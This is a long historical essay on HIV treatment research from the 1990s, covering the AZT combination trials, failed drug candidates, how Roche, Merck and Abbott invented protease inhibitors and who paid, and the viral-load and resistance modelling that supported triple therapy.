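In September 1995, results from two larger trials changed the evidence on treatment with one or two drugs. One of the trials, Delta, ran mainly in Europe. Among its participants who had never taken AZT, 17% of the 703 on AZT alone died during the trial, compared with 10% of the 720 who also took didanosine and 12% of the 708 who also took zalcitabine, according to BioCentury's *AZT combined with ddI or ddC data* (1995). Adding a second drug helped less among participants who had taken AZT before.

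The American trial, ACTG 175, had begun in December 1991 and enrolled 2,467 people with CD4 counts between 200 and 500, BioWorld reported. The death rate was about 45% lower among people taking AZT with didanosine than among those taking AZT alone, but didanosine alone did just as well. Part of the apparent advantage of two drugs over one may therefore have been the advantage of didanosine over AZT.

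Results differed between trials. Saravolatz, Winslow and colleagues (1996), in *Zidovudine alone or in combination with didanosine or zalcitabine in HIV-infected patients*, found that adding either didanosine or zalcitabine to zidovudine did not appear to prolong life among 1,102 people with AIDS or CD4 counts below 200. The 1999 analysis combined six such trials, with 7,700 participants in total, and gave these estimates of three-year survival.

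| Treatment | Alive | Alive with no new AIDS illness |
|---|---|---|
| AZT alone | 59% | 44% |
| AZT and zalcitabine | 63% | 49% |
| AZT and didanosine | 68% | 53% |

Nine more people in every hundred survived, a larger gain than starting AZT early had ever achieved. But almost half of the people on the best pair of drugs had died or developed a new AIDS illness within three years.

The early drug pairs were too weak to stop HIV from copying itself, so it could keep adding mutations. *Past HIV-1 Medications and the Current Status of Combined Antiretroviral Therapy Options* attributes the early drugs' failure to the fact that they all attacked the same step of the virus's life cycle. That cannot be the whole reason, because from the late 1990s doctors kept HIV suppressed for years with two nucleoside analogues and a non-nucleoside inhibitor, all of which block reverse transcriptase.

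### The candidates that never worked

Researchers did try other approaches. Most of the drugs below stopped HIV in the laboratory and then failed in patients.

| Candidate | Intended effect | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Suramin, an old drug for sleeping sickness | Block reverse transcriptase | It was toxic and brought patients no clear benefit |
| Soluble CD4 | Act as a decoy, so that HIV attaches to free CD4 protein instead of cells | It stopped laboratory strains, but virus fresh from patients needed far higher doses |
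| Compound Q, a plant protein | Kill infected cells | It put some patients in a coma and had no proven benefit |
| Roche's Tat inhibitor | Block Tat, a viral protein that speeds up the production of new virus | It had no measurable effect on the virus in patients |
| The first non-nucleoside inhibitors, given alone | Disable reverse transcriptase | Resistant virus took over within weeks |

The first drug was suramin, which De Clercq had identified as an inhibitor of reverse transcriptase before anyone knew of HIV. Broder's laboratory showed in 1984 that it protected human cells from the virus. In *On the Verge of the 3000th Publication*, De Clercq recalls an NIH meeting about suramin in June 1985, at which Broder mentioned a more effective compound, known only by a code name, that turned out to be AZT. Suramin was soon abandoned as a treatment, but testing it had probably helped prepare the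 laboratory that confirmed AZT's activity against the virus.

In February 1993 Yung-Kang Chow, a medical student at Harvard, and colleagues proposed "convergent combination therapy", which would use three drugs against the same HIV enzyme. They had engineered HIV with mutations for resistance to AZT, didanosine and a non-nucleoside inhibitor, and found that it could not grow. This suggested that the virus could not become resistant to all three drugs and survive. Newspapers reported the finding as a possible breakthrough. Within months other laboratories had grown virus that resisted all three drugs, and Chow's group discovered an extra, accidental mutation in its own virus. The group withdrew the claim that summer.

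In June 1993 the AIDS Clinical Trials Group began a trial among 1,313 people with CD4 counts of 50 or less. One of the four groups took AZT, didanosine and the non-nucleoside inhibitor nevirapine. The other three took two nucleoside analogues, either together or in alternate months. When the trial ended three years later, the three-drug group had survived longer than the others.

### The summer of 1993

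The ninth international AIDS conference opened in Berlin in June 1993, two months after Concorde's first results. The mood was bleak. Research had produced three approved drugs, all of the same class, and the best evidence suggested that starting AZT, the main one, early did not improve survival. Adding zalcitabine to AZT had just failed. Experts NIAID had convened that month no longer recommended AZT for everyone with a CD4 count between 200 and 500, and left the choice to patients and their doctors.

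In 1992 the activists Gonsalves and Harrington asked what use faster drug approval was if it only replaced AZT with other "mediocre, toxic, expensive nucleoside analogues". They wanted researchers to find out how HIV destroys the immune system and to try treatments that would repair it. By 1993 many scientists also favoured a return to basic research.

The pessimism in Berlin about future treatment proved badly wrong. Saquinavir had already entered human trials, and combination therapy was three years away. People there were judging the field by trial results for drugs that chemists had discovered by 1986. Trial results lag so far behind laboratory work that the low point for patients and doctors came when the next class of drugs was already well advanced.

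### Which failures were useful

The nucleoside analogues were still needed in 1996, when standard treatment combined two of them with a protease inhibitor. The discovery of resistance was just as necessary, because it showed that a single drug would fail however early the patient started it, and it allowed researchers to choose drugs that the virus needed different mutations to resist. Nevirapine, an early non-nucleoside inhibitor, failed alone but later became part of effective combinations. Virologists learned from soluble CD4 to test drugs on virus from patients as well as on laboratory strains. Compound Q and the Tat inhibitor contributed little, if anything, to triple therapy.

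The repeated trials of AZT in people with few or no symptoms look wasteful. Concorde recorded 347 cases of AIDS or death, more than the seven other published trials of this kind combined. One of the seven, in Europe and Australia, ended after only 16 of its 984 participants had become seriously ill, and three other trials stopped early without a clear answer. Doctors would have learned more from one or two long trials than from several short ones. But long trials would have required hundreds of people to stay on placebo after an early result had favoured the drug, and few patients would have accepted that. Concorde's organisers ended its blinded phase under pressure from participants who wanted to know what they were taking.

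Trials of drug pairs started late. Scientists knew by 1986 that didanosine and zalcitabine blocked HIV, but ACTG 175 did not begin until the end of 1991. If a trial of AZT with didanosine had started in 1989 and reported two or three years earlier than Delta, some patients who died in the early 1990s would have lived longer, and a few would have survived until 1996. Triple therapy would probably not have arrived that much earlier, because doctors would still have needed a strong third drug and a way to measure whether the virus was suppressed.

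Doctors gave patients each new drug as it appeared, usually after the last one had stopped working. This was reasonable when the alternative was no treatment, but it let the virus become resistant to one drug after another. As a result, some of the patients who had joined every trial and tried every drug responded worst to the combinations of 1996.

The surge in American funding paid for only part of the research behind these findings. NIH financed ACTG 019 and ACTG 175, but British and French public money paid for Concorde, and European agencies paid for most of Delta. Larder, working in a drug company's laboratory, made the key discoveries about resistance using virus that American researchers had collected from their patients.

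## How protease inhibitors were invented and who paid

Drug companies invented all three protease inhibitors available to patients by the spring of 1996, and paid most of the cost. Government scientists supplied much of the basic knowledge, but a good part of it had appeared by 1986, before the largest increases in NIH's AIDS budget. The funding surge most clearly affected ritonavir. In 1988 NIH gave the drug's maker, Abbott Laboratories, a small grant, without which the company might not have started the work when it did.

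### Finding the target

Scientists first published HIV's genetic sequence in 1985. It contained instructions for only three enzymes. One looked like a protease, an enzyme that cuts proteins, because it had a run of three amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) also found in pepsin, which digests food in the stomach. Pepsin has this run in each of its two halves, but HIV's enzyme has it only once because two identical copies must join to make one working enzyme. In *Protein crystallography and drug discovery*, the British crystallographer Tom Blundell recalls proposing in 1978, with two other groups, that pepsin had evolved from a similar pair. Companies that wanted better ways to make cheese contributed some of the early knowledge about this family of enzymes.

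*HIV Protease* (Weber, Wang and Harrison, 2021) credits Stephen Oroszlan's group at the National Cancer Institute with much of the groundwork. The group located the protease in HIV's genes, identified where it cuts the viral proteins, and worked out how to produce the enzyme and measure its activity.

The idea of targeting HIV's protease with a drug came from industry. Rick Kramer, a scientist at the Swiss company Roche who was collaborating with US health agencies, produced HIV proteins in yeast and deleted parts of the virus's genes. Without the protease gene, the virus's long protein chains stayed uncut. Roche published the finding in March 1986.

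The uncut chains in yeast left open whether HIV needs the enzyme to infect human cells. Nancy Kohl and colleagues at Merck, the largest American drug company, tested this by replacing one of the protease's 99 amino acids, which left it unable to cut. In February 1988 Kohl saw that virus with the disabled enzyme had stopped spreading from cell to cell, and two repeats confirmed it. Merck published the work that July as *Active human immunodeficiency virus protease is required for viral infectivity* (1988). By then Roche had been working on protease inhibitors for more than a year without this proof.

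### What failed blood-pressure drugs left behind

Pepsin's family also includes renin, an enzyme that starts a chain of reactions raising blood pressure. Merck, Roche, Pfizer and others had spent years trying to block it. Merck's project never led to an approved drug, but it left the company with hundreds of compounds and chemists who knew how to inhibit this kind of enzyme. Within weeks Merck found that several of the compounds blocked HIV's protease, but only weakly. Roche gave the HIV project to its laboratory in Welwyn, north of London, because scientists there had worked on other proteases.

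A magazine account of the race, republished by The Stacks Reader, suggests that Merck and its rivals might never have started work on HIV protease without earlier research on renin. Companies had paid for most of that research, and none of the money came from AIDS research budgets. University laboratories also helped, including Blundell's, whose computer model of renin many of the companies used.

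### How the drugs jam the enzyme

HIV's protease has a channel through the middle, with one aspartic acid from each half of the enzyme facing into it. Once a viral protein is in place, two flexible flaps close over it. The two aspartic acids then direct a water molecule at the bond between two of the protein's amino acids. Just before the bond breaks, its carbon atom is briefly bonded to four atoms instead of three, an arrangement that chemists call a transition state.

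An enzyme binds the transition state more tightly than it binds the protein before or after the cut. Chemists therefore build a molecule that resembles the transition state but has no breakable bond where the enzyme would cut. Nearly all of the approved drugs work this way, according to *Molecular Basis for Drug Resistance in HIV-1 Protease*. The drug's hydroxyl group sits between the protease's two aspartic acids, where water would normally act, and the drug stays bound in the channel, so the viral proteins remain uncut.

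Chemists found it easier to make a molecule that bound tightly to the enzyme than one that worked when swallowed. The pockets inside the enzyme are oily, so a molecule that fits them tends to be oily too and dissolves poorly in water. If chemists add groups that help it dissolve, it may no longer pass through cell membranes. These molecules are also large, and the liver breaks many of them down. *Current and Novel Inhibitors of HIV Protease* attributes saquinavir's weak effect in patients to both poor absorption and breakdown by the liver. Injections were impractical because patients would have needed several a day for years.

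A protease inhibitor must do more than bind the enzyme to work as a treatment. By Merck's figures, about half a nanomole of indinavir per litre occupies half of the enzyme in a test tube, but stopping the virus in cultured cells takes 25 to 50 nanomoles per litre. That is 50 to 100 times as much, probably in part because the drug must first enter the cells. In a patient, it must also survive the gut and the liver.

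### The crystal structures of 1989

Scientists determine the enzyme's shape by growing crystals of it, passing X-rays through them and calculating where each atom lies. Alexander Wlodawer's group at the National Cancer Institute had no HIV protease to crystallize, so it used the matching enzyme from a chicken virus and published that structure in early February 1989. Merck published the structure of HIV's own protease a week later. The two structures differed in how the halves of the enzyme fit together, which mattered to anyone designing a drug from them.

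Wlodawer (2019), in *Memoir*, describes how Stephen Kent, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, synthesized HIV protease chemically, without using living cells, and within weeks supplied enough for good crystals. The resulting structure, which the group published in August 1989, settled the question by showing that Merck had got part of the join wrong. Four months later the group published the first structure of the enzyme with an inhibitor inside it.

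Accounts differ on whether Merck shared its data. According to the article in The Stacks Reader, Merck deposited the position of every atom in a public data bank. Wlodawer remembers that Merck did not release its data, and that for two critical years after April 1990 only the institute's data were freely available. Wlodawer was a competitor, but he needed the data at the time, so he is probably the better witness.

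Roche had settled on saquinavir before anyone published a structure of the enzyme with an inhibitor bound to it. Weber and colleagues are therefore wrong about saquinavir when they write that it and its successors were all based on such structures. In *Inhibitors of HIV-1 Protease*, Wlodawer and Vondrasek (1998) also found that structural studies had played only a limited part in saquinavir's design, although both worked at the National Cancer Institute and had reason to claim a larger one.

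Crystal structures helped Merck develop indinavir and Abbott develop ritonavir, but both companies had their own crystallographers. The institute's free data probably mattered most to companies that started later. For example, chemists used the data to model an early compound in the research that led to nelfinavir, the fourth protease inhibitor to reach the market, in 1997.

### Saquinavir: three years and 250 compounds

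Roche's managers approved the Welwyn project in October 1986. The team had no HIV protease, no test for the enzyme and no laboratory secure enough to grow the virus. It was supposed to choose a drug by the end of 1990, which was possible only if several groups worked at once, each assuming that the others would succeed. *Roche–Saquinavir*, a business case study based largely on the scientists' memories, describes their work.

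The biochemist Noel Roberts based the test on a reaction that chemists had known since the 1930s. He took a short piece of protein that HIV's protease should be able to cut, and added a chemical that turned blue only if the protease had cut it. In September 1987 the test turned blue with an extract from genetically engineered bacteria, which showed that the team had working enzyme. The chemists, led by Joe Martin, had already been making possible inhibitors since the spring.

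Their design relied on the ability of HIV's protease to cut next to the amino acid proline at a place where similar human enzymes cannot. An inhibitor that imitated this site should therefore leave the human enzymes alone, and tests at the University of Cardiff later confirmed this. The team identified six important features in a promising small molecule, varied each separately and then combined the best versions. It had its drug by the autumn of 1989, after making about 250 compounds rather than the thousands that such projects normally required.

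Saquinavir was the strongest candidate and the hardest to make. Its atoms can take 64 arrangements in space, and Roche wanted only one of them. Competitors who knew the formula thought nobody could produce it at a reasonable cost. The first method took 26 steps. Roche's chemists reduced this to 17 and cut the time for a batch from 15 months to 10.

The compound was also poorly absorbed in people, although studies in rats, dogs and monkeys had suggested that enough of it would reach the blood. According to The Stacks Reader, Roche believed in 1989 that every protease inhibitor would have this problem. It therefore went ahead with the compound and tested it in healthy volunteers in 1990, almost three years before Merck first gave indinavir to people. Roche's drug was the weakest of the three but reached the market first.

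### Indinavir: eight years and $700 million

Merck put perhaps 400 people on the problem, compared with Roche's 40, and still took longer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *8 years and $700 million later, how a better drug was found* (1996) follows the project from Kohl's experiment to approval. The project's leader, the molecular biologist Irving Sigal, died in December 1988 when a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie. Several senior scientists then left to start their own company. Together, these losses may have delayed Merck by a year or more.

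In March 1990 Merck gave its first candidate to eight dogs, and it severely damaged their livers. The company had used up the 200 protease inhibitors on its shelves. Its scientists screened tens of thousands of other chemicals without success and then made about 3,000 new ones. A pattern of atoms in Roche's published formula for saquinavir finally led them to indinavir. They added a chemical group that helped the molecule dissolve, and when animals took the drug by mouth, it reached the blood well. Merck needed a year to make the first hundred pounds, enough for about 50 patients, and began human trials in February 1993.

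The early results for indinavir were so good that some at Merck thought they had a cure. Then, on 27 January 1994, the molecular biologist Jon Condra found mutations in the protease of virus from a patient in the trial. Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, phoned Anthony Fauci at NIH and pointed to another test that showed no resistance, but Fauci told him that the drug had met resistance. Resistance soon appeared in more patients. Merck's financial staff suggested dropping indinavir for a backup compound that had not yet entered trials.

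The scientists had two reasons to continue. Patients' immune cell counts had stayed up even as the virus returned, and one man still had no detectable virus after six months. Emilio Emini, Merck's chief virologist, argued that the dose had been too low and that a higher one might leave no virus alive to mutate. Merck raised the dose by half. Its managers were risking company money on an untested explanation, and it is not clear that a government grant would have made that decision easier.

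The newspaper's figure of $700 million covers the whole project, the largest in Merck's history. The magazine puts the total at $1 billion. Even the lower figure is about a tenth of what NIH spent on all AIDS research from FY1988 to FY1995.

### Ritonavir and the NIH grant

Abbott, based near Chicago, came late to AIDS research and with little enthusiasm. It had just lost an earlier AIDS drug in a patent dispute. John Leonard, who ran its antiviral work, did not want to spend much on protease inhibitors, and according to The Stacks Reader, the company assigned only four people to them.

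NIH had set up a grant programme, the National Cooperative Drug Discovery Groups, to get companies, universities and government laboratories to turn findings about HIV into drugs. Abbott won one of the grants in 1988. NIH's record of it lists five linked projects covering the protease gene, the purified enzyme, the synthesis of inhibitors and two ways of determining the structure. Supporting teams would screen soil samples for natural inhibitors and test compounds against the virus. The grant ran from 30 September 1988 to August 1993. Because it began on the last day of FY1988, the money very probably came from that year's enlarged AIDS budget.

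The best evidence of what the grant did is a statement by John Erickson, who started Abbott's protease project and led the research under the grant. In 2004 NIH held a public meeting about ritonavir because Abbott had sharply raised its price. Campaigners argued that taxpayers had helped fund the drug's invention, so the government should use the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 to let other companies make it. NIH (2004) published Erickson's statement with the other comments.

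Erickson recalled that few drug companies were interested in HIV in the late 1980s. The grant paid for a team of specialists and brought prestige, and Abbott probably would not have funded the project then without it. In Erickson's words, it let the scientists take "a risk that management was not yet prepared to take on its own". Erickson said no one could say with certainty whether ritonavir would exist without the grant.

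The government offered help again in 1991. Abbott had a strong inhibitor, A-77003, that worked only as an injection. Erickson's team wanted to test it in patients to find out whether blocking the protease helped them, but Abbott doubted that an injected drug would earn back the cost of trials. NIH agreed to run and pay for the animal studies and the first two phases of human testing, while Abbott would supply the drug. A-77003 failed early in phase 1, but the offer let Abbott explore the idea at little expense while its chemists looked for an oral drug.

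Those chemists had begun by designing symmetrical molecules to match the enzyme's two identical halves. The molecules blocked the virus but dissolved badly. The chemists changed the ends to make A-77003, which dissolved better. Absorption by mouth improved only when they gave up strict symmetry and shortened the molecule, which led to A-80987 and then to ritonavir. By the Berlin conference in June 1993, Abbott had spent about $75 million on the work, and Leonard was about to abandon yet another compound.

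Abbott replied to the campaigners that the grant had been worth $3.47 million, about 1% of the cost, and that the company had spent more than $300 million of its own. NIH's *In the Case of Norvir Manufactured by Abbott Laboratories, Inc* accepted that Abbott had developed ritonavir partly with federal funds, and named six patents that covered it. But NIH refused to intervene because the drug was on sale and NIH thought Congress should deal with prices.

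Abbott and Erickson do not really contradict each other. Most of the $300 million was spent once the project was under way and looking promising, whereas the grant arrived while managers were deciding whether to have a project. By mid-1993 the grant still equalled nearly 5% of what Abbott had spent, and its share was presumably much larger in the first year or two. The grant's final share of the spending is therefore not evidence of what Abbott would have done in 1988 without it.

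Abbott had an interest in making the public contribution look small. Erickson had run the grant and may have overrated its importance, and was recalling events from 16 years earlier. But Leonard's reluctance, as the magazine reported it, supports the claim that managers were unwilling to spend. The magazine's count of four staff may also leave out people paid by the grant. If so, public money paid for part of the team it described as "David" against two Goliaths.

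The grant therefore probably led Abbott to start the project earlier than it would have alone. It is harder to judge how much earlier. Merck's proof that HIV needs its protease had appeared two months before the grant began, and the crystal structures followed within five months. As rivals moved ahead, Abbott's managers might have changed their minds by about 1990, or they might have decided that they were too late.

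### Why companies took the risk

Burroughs Wellcome charged about $10,000 a year for AZT when it went on sale in 1987, an exceptionally high price at the time. At that rate, 50,000 patients would bring in $500 million a year, and forecasters expected far more Americans than that to need treatment. The government also helped make it possible to charge that much by covering AZT for poor patients.

According to The Stacks Reader, AZT's commercial success drew most companies towards drugs that attacked the virus in the same way as AZT, rather than straight to the protease. Merck had four such drugs fail in early trials. AZT had shown that an HIV drug could make money, but companies still needed a scientific reason to try something else.

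Public science and research on renin each gave Merck part of its reason to pursue protease inhibitors. Merck's Sigal also wanted to show that chemists could design a drug to fit a chosen target instead of screening thousands of substances. Reputation mattered too, since Merck prized its image as a socially responsible company. Its finance chief, Judy Lewent, recalled that people in the laboratories felt the work was worthy of a Nobel Prize.

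Erickson remembered HIV as an unusual choice for a company in the late 1980s, but interest grew quickly. By October 1997, thirteen drug companies had determined structures of HIV protease, according to Wlodawer and Vondrasek's list, though only four had an approved protease inhibitor. A full account of private investment would include what the others spent, although it produced no drug in time for 1996.

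The high price of AZT had made Burroughs Wellcome a target of protesters, and Merck's managers worried that the same would happen to them. They began meeting with activists in March 1991, which led to an advisory board that helped design Merck's trials. Abbott, in response, kept its distance from the government. Around 1995 it ended a joint study of ritonavir resistance with Erickson, who had moved to the National Cancer Institute, because it feared that a visible government role would bring pressure to lower the drug's price.

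NIH had encouraged this fear. From 1989 it required companies that worked with its own laboratories to charge a reasonable price for any resulting product. Former senator Birch Bayh, a sponsor of the 1980 law, told NIH's meeting that companies then began to withdraw from such collaborations, and that NIH came to see the rule as a barrier. Bayh was arguing against price controls, but Erickson's experience at Abbott fits his claim.

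### Public and private shares, drug by drug

| Drug | Inventor | Public help with the invention | Company's reported spending | Public help with testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saquinavir | Roche, in Britain | Published science; tests at a British hospital and a university | No figure | ACTG trial in 302 people |
| Indinavir | Merck, in the United States | Published science | Over $700 million | ACTG trial that showed longer survival in 1997 |
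| Ritonavir | Abbott, in the United States | $3.47 million grant and published science | Over $300 million | Government-run trials of the precursor A-77003 |

Saquinavir is the protease inhibitor that owes least to the surge in American research funding. Roche committed to the work in 1986 and did most of it in Britain, and its scientists chose the drug without using the protease's crystal structures. But American public money paid for the 302-person trial whose results formed a large part of Roche's case for approval. Roche could have afforded a trial of that size, but without the public money it might have started later.

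Merck received no known grant for indinavir. It proved for itself that HIV needs the protease, solved the structure with its own staff and borrowed a crucial idea from Roche. It still depended on the published sequence of the virus and on years of public research into retroviruses, which it could not have replaced cheaply. But the sequence and the research were available before the surge, so Merck would still have had them if the AIDS budget had been smaller after 1986.

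Public money covered about 1% of the cost of developing ritonavir, but the NIH grant may have been the whole reason the project began. The grant took roughly one-thousandth of the some $3.7 billion that NIH spent on AIDS from FY1988 to FY1992. If it did start the project, it was one of the best uses NIH found for AIDS money. That would not show that the rest of the money was spent as well, or that NIH could have identified the successful grant in advance.

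The grant probably mattered more to Abbott than to how soon patients got treatment. The FDA approved indinavir only 12 days after ritonavir, so patients would have had a potent protease inhibitor in March 1996 even if Abbott had never made one. Ritonavir later found a use its designers had not expected, because it blocks the liver enzymes that break down many other drugs. Doctors came to prescribe it mainly in small doses to keep other protease inhibitors in the blood for longer, which made drugs such as saquinavir more effective.

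## How triple therapy was shown to work

The evidence for triple therapy came in two stages. By early 1995, researchers could measure how much HIV was in a patient's blood and see within two weeks whether a drug was suppressing it. Direct evidence that three drugs saved more lives than two came only in February 1997. By then, judging by sales figures in The Stacks Reader, more than half of the Americans on HIV drugs had added a protease inhibitor. Doctors had changed treatment largely because of a laboratory measure, only a few years after the Concorde trial led them to distrust another one, the CD4 count.

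### Counting the virus

Early studies found so little HIV in patients' blood that some scientists doubted the virus could be killing CD4 cells directly, as David Ho recalls in *Dynamics of HIV-1 Replication In Vivo* (1997). Ho, a virologist, directed the Aaron Diamond AIDS Research Center in New York. Drug companies usually tracked the virus through p24, one of its proteins, but the test missed small amounts. In January 1994, just after announcing that HIV was undetectable in some patients, Merck learned that a more sensitive test had found the virus in them.

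The more sensitive tests measured the virus's RNA. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies the RNA into DNA and doubles the DNA repeatedly until there is enough to measure. The branched DNA test attaches DNA probes to the RNA without copying it. The probes have many branches, each carrying an enzyme that produces a signal, so the test can detect small amounts of RNA. Each virus particle contains two copies of the RNA, so a viral load of 10,000 copies means 5,000 particles.

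The standard branched DNA test could not detect fewer than 10,000 copies. Ho's laboratory used an improved version that could detect as few as 500. "Undetectable" therefore meant below the limit of a particular test, and a patient with an undetectable viral load could still have a good deal of virus.

Viral load also predicted who would fall ill. In May 1996, John Mellors of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues published results from 180 men in a long-running NIH-funded study. Among the quarter of men with the lowest viral loads at the start, 8% developed AIDS within five years, compared with 62% of the quarter with the highest. Viral load predicted AIDS and death better than the CD4 count did.

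The CD4 count had also predicted illness without being a reliable surrogate endpoint, so viral load's ability to predict illness did not make it one. But viral load had two advantages for testing drugs. It measured what the drugs were meant to reduce, and it responded within days.

### The experiments of January 1995

Viral load can stay level for years in someone who feels well. This could mean that the virus is nearly dormant, as many scientists believed, or that the body is making and destroying huge amounts of virus at the same rate. Researchers cannot tell which is true from repeated measurements of a steady level, but they can by giving a drug that suddenly blocks the virus. Viral load should then fall quickly if the body has been clearing virus quickly, and slowly if the virus is nearly dormant.

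Ho, Neumann and colleagues, in *Rapid turnover of plasma virions and CD4 lymphocytes in HIV-1 infection*, gave ritonavir to 20 patients with CD4 counts between 36 and 490. Viral load collapsed in every one of them, by 98.5% on average within two weeks. It fell along an exponential curve:

V(t) = V(0) × e^(−St)

Here V(0) is the viral load at the start, V(t) is the viral load after t days, and S is the rate of decline. The half-life, which is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by S, averaged 2.1 days and ranged from 1.3 to 3.3. Since viral load had been steady before treatment, patients must have been producing virus as fast as they cleared it. Ho and colleagues estimated the minimum production at about 680 million particles a day.

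CD4 counts rose in all 18 patients whose counts could be analysed. The group estimated from the speed of the rise that patients had been losing and replacing roughly two billion CD4 cells a day. It compared the immune system to a sink with the tap and drain wide open, and argued for plugging the drain by stopping the loss of cells. The virus disappeared about as fast in patients with low CD4 counts as in those with high ones, so the same process seemed to continue throughout the disease.

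Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (1995), in *Viral dynamics in human immunodeficiency virus type 1 infection*, found almost the same half-life, 2.0 days, in 22 patients. They used ritonavir, indinavir and nevirapine. Because nevirapine blocks a different enzyme from the other two, the result was unlikely to be specific to one drug. The two groups worked separately but published in the same issue of *Nature*. According to The Stacks Reader, Ho and George Shaw of the University of Alabama at Birmingham learned that their results matched when a colleague at dinner asked how fast the virus turned over and both gave the same answer.

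The Alabama group also tracked resistance in four patients who added nevirapine to drugs they were already taking, sequencing the virus's genes as treatment went on. In one patient, all 80 copies of the reverse transcriptase gene tested before treatment produced an enzyme that nevirapine could block. After two weeks 62% of the copies were resistant, and after four weeks all were. In all four patients, viral load returned to its starting level within 6 to 20 weeks.

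Three of those four were taking three drugs (AZT, didanosine and nevirapine), but the first two were no longer controlling the virus when nevirapine was added. The virus therefore only had to become resistant to nevirapine, so the number of drugs mattered less than how many still worked.

The results also changed companies' plans. Abbott owned Ho's data and was reluctant to release them because it had not yet decided whether to market ritonavir. After meeting Ho and one of Shaw's colleagues, its managers agreed to publish the data and go ahead with the drug. They planned to fit several years of clinical testing into less than one. Merck then approved a trial programme for indinavir with 4,800 patients in 11 countries. Without a measure that gave an answer in two weeks, both companies would have had to commit later or with much less evidence.

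Public money paid for only part of this work. Ho's study had support from Abbott, NIH, a federal laboratory at Los Alamos and private foundations. The Alabama study had money from NIH and the US Army, and support from the maker of nevirapine and Britain's Wellcome Trust. Ho's centre existed because Irene Diamond, the widow of a New York property developer, paid for it.

### A model of the infection

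The two-day half-life mixed together two processes, the removal of free virus and the death of the cells producing it. Perelson, Neumann and colleagues (1996), in *HIV-1 Dynamics in Vivo*, separated them. They gave ritonavir to five patients and measured viral load 15 times in the first week, where the earlier study had measured it every three days. Before treatment, their model has one equation for infected cells and one for free virus:

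dI/dt = kVT − δI

dV/dt = NδI − cV

The left-hand sides are rates of change over time. The first equation gives the number of newly infected cells minus the number of infected cells that die. The second gives the virus that infected cells release minus the virus the body clears.

| Symbol | Meaning | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| T | Uninfected cells that the virus can enter | Assumed constant for the week |
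| I | Infected cells that are producing virus | Not measured directly |
| V | Virus particles per millilitre of plasma | 216,000 before treatment |
| k | How readily virus infects cells | Not estimated separately |
| δ | Rate at which infected cells die | 0.49 per day |
| N | Particles that one infected cell makes in its lifetime | Not estimated separately |
| c | Rate at which the body clears free virus | 3.07 per day |

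Infected cells still release particles after a patient takes a protease inhibitor, but the new particles are non-infectious. The model splits V into infectious particles made before the drug took effect, which disappear at rate c, and non-infectious ones made afterwards. For about a day, the old particles keep infecting cells and total viral load hardly changes, then it drops. The length of this "shoulder" helps determine c, and the later slope gives δ. All five patients had the shoulder, as the drug's mechanism predicts. In one patient, the researchers also measured the loss of infectious virus directly and found a rate of 3.0 per day. The model's estimate for that patient was 2.06, and the difference was within the estimate's wide margin of error.

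Free virus had a half-life of about six hours, and infected cells had a half-life of 1.6 days. A generation, from the release of one particle to the release of its descendants, took 2.6 days, so the virus went through about 140 generations a year.

Before treatment, virus levels are steady, so the body must make as much virus each day as it clears. Daily production per millilitre therefore equals the clearance rate (c) times the concentration of virus (V). One patient had 77,000 particles per millilitre and a clearance rate of 3.09 a day, which gives about 238,000 new particles per millilitre per day, or 3.1 billion a day in roughly 13 litres of body fluid. The average for the five patients was 10.3 billion a day.

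This figure is an average from very few patients. Production ranged from 0.4 to 32.1 billion, and the patient with the highest production accounts for more than 60% of the total. Without that patient, the average is 4.8 billion. But the figure is probably too low, because the model assumed that ritonavir worked perfectly and that no new target cells appeared. By 1997 Ho thought the true rate was 10 to 30 times higher. *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection* (Perelson and Ribeiro, 2013) gives the half-life of free virus as about 45 minutes, which also implies much faster production.

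### The arithmetic of resistance

Most of these particles never infect a cell. Perelson and Ribeiro cite an estimate of about 100 million (10⁸) newly infected cells a day. HIV makes about three errors per 100,000 letters when it copies its RNA into DNA, and two-thirds of these errors swap one letter for another. Each letter can be swapped for any of three others, so the chance of one specific swap is a little under one in 100,000, or roughly 10⁻⁵.

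If resistance to each drug requires only one specific mutation, and these mutations occur independently, the number of new mutants a day resistant to all the drugs is 10⁸ × (10⁻⁵)ⁿ, where n is the number of drugs.

| Resistant to | Chance per newly infected cell | New mutants |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 a day |
| Two drugs | 10⁻¹⁰ | One every 100 days |
| Three drugs | 10⁻¹⁵ | One every 27,000 years |

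Coffin's *HIV population dynamics in vivo* (1995) had already linked the virus's rapid turnover to its capacity to evolve. Perelson and colleagues concluded that single drugs were bound to fail, since a patient starting one drug already has virus that resists it. Resistance to two drugs is unlikely to emerge within a few months but could do so over the years an infection lasts. With three drugs, the virus should almost never acquire the necessary combination of mutations by chance.

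The calculation also explains why adding drugs one at a time was a poor strategy. After AZT has failed, nearly all of a patient's virus resists it, so AZT no longer reduces the number of suitable mutants. Adding one new drug then leaves 1,000 of them a day, as if the patient were taking that drug alone. Adding two new drugs together leaves one suitable mutant every 100 days.

### Where the arithmetic fails

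Resistance mutations can accumulate one at a time, because a virus with one mutation can survive and multiply before treatment, and its descendants can pick up a second. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the model in *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection* puts the frequencies of viruses with one, two and three resistance mutations at about 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ before treatment. At a frequency of 10⁻⁹, 10⁸ infections a day would include a triple mutant about every ten days. Under milder assumptions, triple mutants usually do not exist before treatment.

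Recombination can also speed up the development of resistance to multiple drugs. If two viruses, each resistant to a different drug, infect the same cell, a new particle can carry one RNA copy from each. In the next cell, reverse transcriptase can switch between the copies and produce a single genome that resists both drugs. Recombination can also separate resistance mutations that are already combined, so its net effect depends on how often two viruses enter one cell.

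Some errors in the calculation make resistance seem easier to develop than it is. High-level resistance to AZT takes three or four mutations instead of one, and resistance often makes the virus multiply more slowly without the drug.

The evidence that fits the arithmetic least well comes from people whose triple therapy failed. If the arithmetic were the whole explanation, their virus should resist all three drugs. Feder, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*, re-examined a trial in which 327 people took lamivudine, stavudine and the protease inhibitor nelfinavir. Within two years 79 of them, or 24%, had resistant virus, but only eight had virus that resisted all three drugs. About half of the rest had virus resistant to one drug, and the other half to two. Resistance to lamivudine nearly always came first. The virus evidently became resistant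 to the drugs one at a time, perhaps because the drugs' levels differ between parts of the body, or fall at different speeds when a patient misses a dose.

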